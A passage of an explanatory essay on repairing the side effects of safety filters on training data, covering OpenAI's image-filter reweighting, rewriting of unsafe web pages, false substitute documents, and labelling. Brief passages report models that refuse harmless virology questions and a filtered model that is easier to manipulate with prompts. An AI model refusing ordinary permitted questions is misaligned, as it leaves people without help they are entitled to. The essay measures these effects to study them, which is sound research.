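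OpenAI deliberately set the filter threshold to delete too much, explaining that it could teach a model something new later but would find it much harder to make a model forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted images didn't violate the company's content policy.

OpenAI checked the filters by training one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the unfiltered images and another on the filtered images. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

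OpenAI suspected two causes. Women might appear in sexualised pictures more often than men, and the classifiers might be biased against images of women. The same two causes, true co-occurrence and classifier mistakes, lower the keep probability of neighbouring concepts in text.

The filters used only the images, but OpenAI could measure their effect by counting words in the captions. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

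These figures seem too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If women had appeared in 30% of the original images of chief executives, and the filter had removed those images at the same rates as other images of women and men, the women's share would have fallen only to about 28%. Perhaps the filter deleted female executives at an unusually high rate, which wouldn't show up in counts of single words. The model may also have exaggerated an imbalance in its data, or OpenAI may have looked at only a few pictures. The post doesn't include enough detail to tell.

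OpenAI explained its repair with an example of a dataset containing equal numbers of cat and dog pictures. A filter deletes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, so cats make up two-thirds of what remains. Doubling the loss on every dog picture restores the balance. Inverse probability weighting would give dogs a weight of 4 and cats a weight of 2, which restores the same balance because only the ratio matters.

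In a real dataset, nobody has a complete list of the groups that a filter affects. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. It then gave each kept image this weight:

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier put the chance that an image came from the unfiltered dataset at 80%, the weight was 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

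This is inverse probability weighting in another form. In the "pathogen" example, laboratory methods made up 30% of the documents before filtering and about 8.5% afterwards, a ratio of about 3.5. The same calculation gives 0.78 for outbreak control and 0.74 for farming. These ratios are the earlier weights of 5, 1.11 and 1.05, each multiplied by the overall keep probability of 0.705. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026), a paper about training models on people's corrections, gives the general formula, which requires every keep probability to be above zero.

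### Why the classifier had to be weak

A classifier accurate enough to learn the filter's exact rule would have been useless for reweighting. The weights apply only to the kept images, which had all passed the filter, so they would all have received the same weight. A classifier that could not distinguish the two datasets would have given every image a weight of one.

OpenAI wanted a classifier between these extremes, one that could detect broad categories but could not confidently predict whether the filter would delete a particular image. The company used a linear probe on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. This approach resembles grouping documents by topic and relies on the same assumption, that the kept items in a category can stand in for the deleted ones.

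Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*. They had a large, biased collection of images and a smaller reference collection with the mix they wanted. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its probabilities to weight the biased images. In tests on celebrity photographs, the method reduced bias by up to 34.6% on average compared with the alternatives.

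Choi and colleagues assume that every kind of image in one collection can also appear in the other, which is the overlap condition. They also recommend checking that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, so that images it rates at 80% come from the reference collection about 80% of the time. They describe this check as necessary but not sufficient. For a safety filter, the probabilities must be accurate for broad categories without revealing what happened to each image.

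### What the weights achieved

After OpenAI trained its filtered model further with the weights, the model's pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model on the biased examples the company had found. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" in the captions were each within about 1% of their values before filtering. The changes in frequency also shrank for most of the other words OpenAI checked.

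The caption counts are a useful test because the classifier that set the weights had seen only images. But they describe the weighted dataset, not the model. The word "woman" could return to its old frequency even if most of the extra weight went to pictures of women in swimwear, which are probably closer to what the filter deleted than pictures of women in offices. The change in the generated images is therefore better evidence that the repair worked, but OpenAI gave no figures for it.

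The post also gives no figures for explicit output after reweighting. Measuring it would be useful because OpenAI applied the weights through further training, and Friedrich and colleagues found that further training can raise unsafe output even when the pictures are safe.

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added more specific ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualisation. According to the card, this gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The card doesn't mention weights when it discusses data filtering, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still used them.

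In early testing, DALL·E 3's pictures of people tended to show subjects who were white, young and female. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to users' requests. The new skew towards women suggests that undoing a filter's effect on the data doesn't guarantee balanced output. It doesn't show that the looser filter had overcorrected, because the requests and the rewriting of prompts also affected who appeared.

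Loosening the filter has an advantage over reweighting because it restores real images instead of giving the remaining ones more weight. But it also restores some of the material the filter was meant to remove. OpenAI could accept this more easily for mildly sexual images, which it had other ways of blocking, than a developer could for weapons instructions.

### Could weights restore the dangerous knowledge?

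The documents with the largest weights are the ones most like those that the filter deleted. They may include dangerous documents that it missed.

Suppose that 60 of the original 300 laboratory documents were dangerous. The filter missed 3 of these and kept 57 harmless ones. If each remaining laboratory document has a weight of 5, the 3 dangerous ones count as 15, a quarter of the original 60.

More precise weights would make this worse. If the weighting classifier could tell dangerous documents from harmless ones, it would give each remaining dangerous document a weight of 20, because the filter kept only 5% of them. The 3 documents the filter missed would then count as 60, the number before filtering. Three documents contain less information than 60 different ones, but the weights would still undo the filter's effect on how often dangerous text appears in training.

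Even a small amount of text might matter. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early language model whose developers tried to train it only on English. Some English documents contained short French passages, and the model still picked up basic French. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of training on medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. Those tokens all came at the end of training, however, and a few missed documents scattered through a corpus would probably have less effect.

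A developer can reduce this risk by weighting the surviving documents to match the corpus that would have remained if the filter had deleted only the dangerous documents. In the example, that corpus would contain 240 harmless laboratory documents, so each of the 57 that survived needs a weight of about 4.2. The 3 dangerous documents that survived should get a weight of zero.

Those 3 are hard to find because the filter has already missed them. But only a few documents would receive large weights, so a developer can check them more carefully than it could check the whole corpus. Rathi and Radford found their best labelling method too expensive to use on everything, so they trained cheaper classifiers to imitate it. A developer could save the better method for the documents with large weights.

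The developer could also give no extra weight to documents that came close to the filter's threshold. This is safer, but the documents that do get extra weight are then less like the deleted ones, so they are poorer substitutes. Token-level filtering may reduce the need for reweighting, because it keeps more of the harmless text.

### Do large networks ignore weights?

Reweighting might also have little effect on the model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting errors on one animal up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. The weighting had a clear effect early in training, but after hundreds of passes through the same images, networks trained with very different weightings classified similar proportions of new images as dogs.

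One of their experiments closely resembles filtering. They deleted some pictures of one animal, then used weights to compensate. The deletion made the networks favour the other animal, and the weights didn't correct this.

The likely reason is that a large network can eventually classify every training image correctly. Weights matter when a model has to trade one mistake for another, such as getting a cat wrong to get a dog right, and a network that makes no mistakes has no such trade-offs. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows mathematically that when a simple linear model can separate its training examples perfectly, weights affect how quickly it approaches its final solution but not what that solution is. When it can't separate them, the weights help determine the solution.

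*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) supported the original finding. It repeated the test with cats and dogs, and the effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 passes. However, Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect by penalizing large values inside the network, and *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) found that a different loss function can make the weights matter again.

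Language models are probably less affected, partly because the same words can continue differently in different documents in their usual training data, so a model can't predict every next word with certainty. In the earlier example, some documents followed "the laboratory grew the bacteria to" with text about vaccines and others with text about antibiotics. The model must divide its probability between the two, and weighting the documents changes which division is best.

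Developers also usually train language models on most of their text only once or a few times. EleutherAI, for example, trained its filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data. In a language task that Byrd and Lipton tested, the effect of their more extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas developers normally fine-tune the model they used, BERT, for three or four. Weights should therefore still matter in ordinary language-model training, although this is an inference from other tasks. The inference would be less safe if a developer repeated a small corpus many times.

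Multilingual models offer more direct evidence that changing the mix of text works. One large web corpus contains 2,733 billion tokens of English and only 1 billion of Swahili. The multilingual model mT5 was trained on this corpus with Swahili sampled much more often than its share of the text, so it saw about 11 tokens of English for each token of Swahili.

Repeating documents like this may work better than multiplying their loss. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in machine translation, where some languages had far less data than others. Given enough training, both reached about the same loss on new text. But weighting made the model's updates more erratic, with a variance of 2.25 compared with 0.62 for repetition, and learning was slower.

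Repeating examples has an advantage over giving them larger weights because a model learns from small batches. A heavily weighted example appears rarely and causes a large change when it does, while a repeated example causes smaller changes more often. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) found the same advantage in several other tasks.

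A model may memorise text that is repeated in its training data. In the translation experiments, models trained too often on the rarer language started to do worse on new sentences in it. The researchers got better results by repeating those examples heavily at first and less often later. OpenAI also found that the images its earlier models reproduced almost exactly had many near-duplicates in the training data. For a safety filter, this is another reason to check the documents with the largest weights, since a model is more likely to memorise a dangerous document if it is trained on it five times instead of once.

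### Which distribution should the weights restore?

Inverse probability weighting restores the proportions of the unfiltered corpus, but those proportions may not be desirable. For example, weighting could undo the word list's effect on African American English in C4, but Deas and colleagues found that the dialect was scarce in C4 even before the word list was applied, and that it is often misrepresented in open training corpora. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, deleting toxic sentences made a small model less biased, so restoring all the original associations could make it more biased again.

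OpenAI acknowledged this problem but said that correcting biases in the original images was beyond the scope of its work. It said it wanted only to keep the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one. By that standard, a filtered model that drew mostly male chief executives would be a success if the unfiltered model had done the same.

This goal is modest but practical. A developer has the unfiltered data and can measure exactly how far the filter moved each proportion, without deciding what share of chief executives should be women. The goal also separates the damage done by the filter from problems that were already in the data. If a developer corrected both together, people outside the company would find it hard to tell whether a change in the model came from the company's safety policy or its views about representation.

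The corpus without its dangerous documents is probably a better target for most safety filters. In the "pathogen" example, it would contain 400 documents on outbreaks, 240 on laboratory methods and 300 on farming, or about 43%, 26% and 32%. Those shares are close to the original ones, but matching them doesn't require the weights to make up for documents that the developer meant to delete. Calculating them requires an estimate of how many deletions were mistakes, which an audit could provide.

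A developer who wants to go further can choose a separate reference collection, as Choi and colleagues did. For veterinary questions about anthrax, textbooks and official guidance might be a better reference than the web. But someone has to choose those books, and Choi and colleagues doubt that any dataset is entirely free of bias. The choice is harder for subjects such as gender or religion, where people disagree about what a fair mix would be.

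### Reweighting in language models

Language-model developers already reweight training data for other reasons. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) surveys methods that change the influence of individual documents or whole sources, mostly to make training more efficient or improve performance. *ToReMi* (2025) labels documents by topic and changes the weight of each topic during training, partly according to how poorly the model predicts it. Developers could use many of the same methods to compensate for a filter.

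These methods could also interfere with such a repair. If a developer chooses the final mix of sources by its scores on general benchmarks, that choice may change the shares of neighbouring concepts more than the safety filter did. The weights that correct for the filter would then have to account for the final mix.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether reweighting repairs the side effects of safety filtering in a language model. Frauen and colleagues identify toxicity filtering as a source of selection bias but don't test a correction.

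The nearest experiment used weights for a different purpose. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) filtered harmful examples out of the data for a later stage of training, then gave more weight to the remaining examples that most resembled a safe reference set. Weights alone lowered the harmfulness score from 0.43 to 0.38, while filtering alone lowered it to 0.21. Using both gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. A developer can therefore combine filtering with reweighting, but the weights in this experiment favoured text unlike the deleted category. A repair would give more weight to harmless text close to that category.

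Researchers could test the weights directly by adding one more model to the paired-training experiment proposed earlier. They would train it on the filtered corpus with weights and compare it with the models trained on the unfiltered corpus and on the filtered corpus without weights. If the weights work, the odds of farming over laboratory methods should fall from 4.75:1 back towards 1:1.

The researchers should also test professional virology separately from school biology, to see whether the repair extends to the kinds of document that the filter deleted most. They also need to measure hazardous knowledge, preferably with the stricter tests that EleutherAI used. A repair that raised the virology score by a few points and the hazardous-knowledge score by as much would be no better than a looser filter.

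## Rewriting or replacing what was deleted

Reweighting can only use documents that survived the filter. If the filter deleted nearly everything on a subject, a developer who wants the model to learn about it has to add other text to replace what was deleted. Survey statisticians do something similar when they impute missing answers.

### What imputation requires

In the survey example, half of the older people didn't report their income, and those who did earned £50,000 on average. Filling each gap with a random draw preserves more of the variation in incomes than filling every gap with that average, as the flow-matching experiments showed. Each draw should come from the incomes that person might plausibly have, given everything the survey recorded about them.

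One set of random draws still has a flaw, because any later calculation treats the guesses as real answers. Rubin's solution was *multiple imputation*, in which the statistician fills the gaps several times with different draws, repeats the calculation on each completed dataset and combines the results:

total variance = average variance within each dataset + (1 + 1/m) × variance between the datasets

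Here *m* is the number of completed datasets. Suppose *m* is five, and the datasets give average incomes of £39,600, £39,800, £40,100, £40,200 and £40,300, each with a standard error of £500. The combined estimate is £40,000, with a standard error of about £590. The extra £90 reflects uncertainty about the missing incomes.

### Why a developer wants imperfect substitutes

A developer can check what the deleted documents contained, but it wants to replace them with text that keeps their harmless associations and omits the dangerous content.

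*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a similar task. A language model rewrites each document to pass a test, such as containing no private information, while staying as close as possible to the original. This describes the developer's problem better than imputation does, but someone still has to define "close". For repairing a filter's side effects, it should mean that harmless concepts appear together about as often as before. A rewrite could keep a document's general meaning without preserving how often those concepts appear together.

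In the "pathogen" example, the filter deleted 240 laboratory documents, 57 of them dangerous and 183 harmless. An ideal rewriter would return the harmless documents almost unchanged and remove only the dangerous parts of the others. Token-level filtering also treats parts of a document differently, but a rewriter can repair the text around what it removes.

Abusive language is easier to rewrite than dangerous knowledge. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to find toxic passages and rewrite them with the same meaning, to produce a corpus that can directly replace the original. A rewriter can make an insulting restaurant review polite and keep the complaint that the soup was cold. But polite instructions for growing anthrax are still dangerous, so a rewriter has to change their meaning.

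Some replacements are not chosen to resemble the deleted text. *Alignment Pretraining* replaced the documents its keyword filter removed with documents drawn at random from the kept corpus. In the "pathogen" example, this would leave laboratory methods at about 9% of the documents, the same share as after filtering.

### Rewriting unsafe web pages

The most detailed experiment with rewriting is in *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025). They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text.

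They first had an OpenAI model score a sample of web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They then scored the rest with both a small classifier trained on those examples and a larger language model, and gave each page the higher of the two scores. This catches more unsafe pages but also flags more harmless ones.

The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3, adding context about why the material was sensitive. Twelve prompts varied the format, so that a page might become a podcast or a classroom lecture, and the rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens of new text. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The researchers then turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

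The table shows the effect of each step. The second column gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with. All the models had learned to refuse such requests, but the researchers then trained them further on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The other columns give scores on general tests, including TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

| Training text | Harmful requests met | Average of nine tests | TriviaQA |
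|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Plus refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Deletion alone made the model slightly more willing to help with harmful requests, and rewriting made it less willing. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. EleutherAI later tested two of these models and found the filtered one also much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples of harmful answers.

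But these results measure the model's willingness to comply, not whether it has learned the right associations. Rewritten pages may also help simply because they are clear and well organised. Training a model on rewritten harmless pages would have tested this, but the table includes no such model.

### What a rewriter adds and leaves out

One published example rewrites a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the page, such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks a parent about an old postcard of people "hanging from trees", and the parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism.

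The published part of the conversation leaves out Duluth, the date and the souvenir trade. It also adds the trees, which the original page doesn't mention; the mob in Duluth used a light pole. The rewriter apparently filled in a typical detail, much as the small language models filled a grammatical gap from related sentences. This is a small error in a history of lynching, but similar errors across millions of pages could replace unusual facts with typical ones.

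The warnings can distort associations too. Maini and colleagues told the rewriter to put disclaimers before sensitive ideas. If most of the surviving text about laboratory methods came with such disclaimers, a model could learn that ordinary laboratory work is suspicious. A vet asking how to test a cow for anthrax might then get a lecture on safety.

A rewriting model can also be wrong about what needs changing. In early tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harm score of 4 to a cheerful article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Because of mistakes like this, Maini and colleagues chose another model for scoring, but they kept Llama for rewriting.

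The method also has no equivalent of multiple imputation. The 12 prompts vary the style, but they don't show where the rewriter was unsure. A developer could ask for several rewrites of the same page and look for claims that appear in only some of them. The model that invented the trees in one version might not do so in the next, and the difference would be easy to spot. This check would still miss any mistake that the rewriter makes every time.

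### Does rewriting preserve facts?

Maini and colleagues warn that a model trained only on safe text could lose factual knowledge. But in their test of factual recall, the model trained with rewritten pages scored 1.6 points lower than the one trained on safe pages alone.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests the opposite. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 600 billion tokens each. One received rewritten pages and refusals from the start, the second after 20% of training, and the third after 60%, while the fourth trained only on safe text. They scored 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8% and 6.0% on TriviaQA, respectively, so the model with the most rewritten text recalled about twice as many facts as the one with none.

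The scores are much lower than in the first study, so the two tests probably differed. Sam and colleagues also had no model trained on the original text, so we can't tell how much of the lost knowledge the rewriting restored. They suspect that the synthetic text is simply good to learn from. TriviaQA is another broad test, and a poor measure of knowledge about the subjects closest to the deleted pages.

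Jiang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that comes much closer to measuring a repair. They invented 10,000 companies, each with a current chief executive whose name was public and an incoming one whose name was private. They then trained small models, each on one of three versions of the records: the originals, a version with what a commercial privacy tool detected as personal information removed, and a version rewritten by a language model.

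| Training records | Public questions right | Private questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted by the privacy tool | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

The privacy tool removed people's names whether or not they were private, so the model learned none of the public facts. Rewriting kept about three-quarters of the model's accuracy on public facts and removed all of its accuracy on private ones. A developer would want this from a repair, because the current chief executive's name is a neighbouring concept in the strict sense, meaning a harmless fact closely related to the one being removed.

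The task was unusually easy, though, because each record clearly separated the private name from the public ones, and knowing the current chief executive doesn't help anyone guess the next. Dangerous laboratory skills are harder to separate from useful ones, because much of what a vaccine researcher needs to know would also help someone make a weapon.

Jiang and colleagues also rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan, the forum used in the earlier experiment on toxicity. The average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, and a model trained on the rewrites answered 92% of questions about facts in the original messages. But the same prompt produced the rewrites and extracted the facts for the questions, so any fact missed at that step could be missing from both the rewrites and the questions.

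A more useful result for repair is that the rewritten messages were almost as varied as the originals. When the researchers instead had a model invent conversations from scratch, pairs of conversations shared about three times as many two-word phrases as pairs of real messages did. Starting from real documents therefore seems to preserve variety, as random draws do when used to fill in missing survey answers.

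Rewriting takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, processing a dataset takes about a third as much computation as training on it. But a safety developer would need to rewrite only the text its filter flagged. If the filter flagged 8% of the text, rewriting it would take less than 3% of the computation used for training.

### When the substitutes are false

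EleutherAI instead tried replacing the deleted material with false information about biological weapons, hoping this would make a filtered model even harder to retrain for harmful purposes. Its researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite about 24,000 biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the papers drastically and kept returning to high-school cell biology. The researchers then mixed these documents into the final stage of training.

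The false documents slightly slowed the model's relearning of hazardous biology on multiple-choice tests, but there was no compelling evidence that they worked better than filtering alone. They often raised the model's score on hazardous knowledge, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. This surprised them, partly because Anthropic had reported success with a similar method on a smaller scale.

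The researchers offer two explanations. The false papers were still full of biology, which may have made the model better at guessing answers from superficial clues in the tests. They also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors didn't add up to a consistent false account that the model could learn.

The missing-data account suggests a related explanation. A paper with one false claim still contains many true associations, such as which proteins belong to which virus. If each paper contains a different error, the true associations recur across papers but the errors don't, so the model could learn more from the associations than from the errors. EleutherAI didn't test this, but researchers could by comparing models trained on papers that all contain the same error with models trained on papers that each contain a different one.

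False documents would be a poor repair even if they worked as a safeguard, because their errors could spread to neighbouring concepts. The experiment also points to a risk with truthful rewrites, since text close to a dangerous subject can raise a model's score on a test of that subject even when nobody intended to teach it.

### Keeping the text and labelling it

A developer can also avoid the gap by keeping the unwanted text and labelling it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models (124 million parameters) on text in which a marker before each sentence showed whether a classifier had rated it good or bad. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker.

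The model's average output toxicity fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, while its performance on general language tasks stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Filtering also reduced toxicity a lot, but in two other experiments, on personal information and badly formatted code, it damaged general ability more than any other method tested.

Labelling gives up the main advantage of deletion, because the model still learns the unwanted content. Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that would make the first one produce it, and the prompts were still getting more effective after ten rounds.

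Labelling may not fix the skewed probabilities either. Suppose the filter assigns each document a single label and the model learns the proportions exactly. When the model writes under the "good" label, it will follow the proportions among good documents, which are the same as those in the kept corpus. In the "pathogen" example, laboratory methods would again make up 9% of what it writes. Training on the other laboratory documents should help the model understand the subject, but it also teaches the model that those documents belong under the other label.

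Maini and colleagues used labels differently, scattering a warning marker through unsafe passages at about 5% of positions. At each step of generation, they took several possible continuations from the trained model and dropped the half that seemed most likely to lead to the marker. Together with the rewritten text and refusals, this reduced compliance with harmful requests to 8.4%.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) presents a more recent method and tests a neighbouring subject directly. The researchers further trained existing models on biology papers with a marker before each hazardous sentence. They then taught the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. Users cannot use the marker.

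With this method, the main model, which had 14 billion parameters, refused 33 of 166 harmless virology questions, compared with 97 after ordinary refusal training. When it had to write its own answers, it got 29.5% of the virology questions right, compared with 34.3% for the original model and 21.7% after refusal training. The models with more knowledge of the hazardous answers were better at refusing only hazardous questions.

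This is good evidence that learning a dangerous subject can help a model preserve a neighbouring one, although the model still refused a fifth of the virology questions. However, the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. Lee and colleagues assume that a company keeps the model on its own servers and controls the marker. Anyone who could download the model might be able to train the refusals away, which is the situation EleutherAI's filters were meant for.

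### Has anyone measured a repair?

A full test of a repair would need an unfiltered model, a model trained on the filtered data, a repaired model, and a measure of the concepts that deletion distorted. Each existing study lacks at least one of these.

| Study | Method | Unfiltered model | Deletion-only model | Closest test of neighbouring concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Rewriting | Yes | Yes | Willingness to answer harmless requests on sensitive topics |
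| Sam and colleagues | Rewriting | No | Yes | General trivia |
| Jiang and colleagues | Rewriting | Yes | Redaction instead | Public facts in the same records |
| Lee and colleagues | Labelling | Yes | No | Virology questions |

Jiang and colleagues come closest, but they fine-tuned models on invented company records, and their test concerned privacy. Maini and colleagues trained all the models a test would need. If those models are still available, someone could ask them about subjects close to those of the pages that scored 1 to 5, which would take far less compute than training new models.

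### A comparison of repairs

A purpose-built experiment should use a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, so that the researchers can publish the documents they delete. Human infectious disease would work well, with animal disease and laboratory methods as neighbouring concepts. The researchers would train five kinds of model on the same number of tokens, with several runs of each:

| Model | Training text |
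|---|---|
| Unfiltered | The original corpus |
| Deletion | The kept corpus, topped up with random kept documents |
| Reweighting | The kept corpus, with extra weight on depleted topics |
| Rewriting | The kept corpus plus rewritten versions of the deleted documents |
| Rewriting control | The kept corpus plus rewritten versions of random kept documents |

The control separates the benefit of restoring a deleted subject from the benefit of training on clear synthetic text. If the control improves as much on animal disease as the rewriting model does, restoring the deleted subject explains little of the improvement.

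Before training anything, the researchers should calculate association scores in each version of the corpus. This would take little compute and would show whether the rewriter had added its own distortions, such as a warning beside every mention of a laboratory. If it had, they could revise the prompts.

After training, they would measure how much of the filter's effect on each pair of concepts a repair had undone:

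share undone = (D − R) / (D − U)

Here *U*, *D* and *R* are the logarithms of the odds that the unfiltered, deletion and repaired models give to one concept over another. In the "pathogen" example, the odds of farming over laboratory methods were 1:1 before filtering and 4.75:1 afterwards. A repair that brought them down to 2:1 would undo about 56% of the shift. The ideal score is below 100%, because some of the original laboratory documents were dangerous. Deleting only those would leave odds of 1.25:1, a score of about 86%.

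The researchers should also ask the models detailed questions about the neighbouring subjects, without answer options, and record their wrong answers. Rewriting could bring back some details that reweighting can't, but it may also introduce errors that the other models don't make.

Finally, the researchers need to test each model on the deleted category, immediately and after some retraining. They should run the same tests on a few models trained with looser filters, because loosening the filter is the simplest repair. Rewriting is worth doing only if it restores more knowledge of animal disease than a looser filter that lets through the same amount of information about human disease. If reweighting does as well as rewriting in that comparison, a developer should prefer it, since it takes far less work and adds no invented details to the training data.
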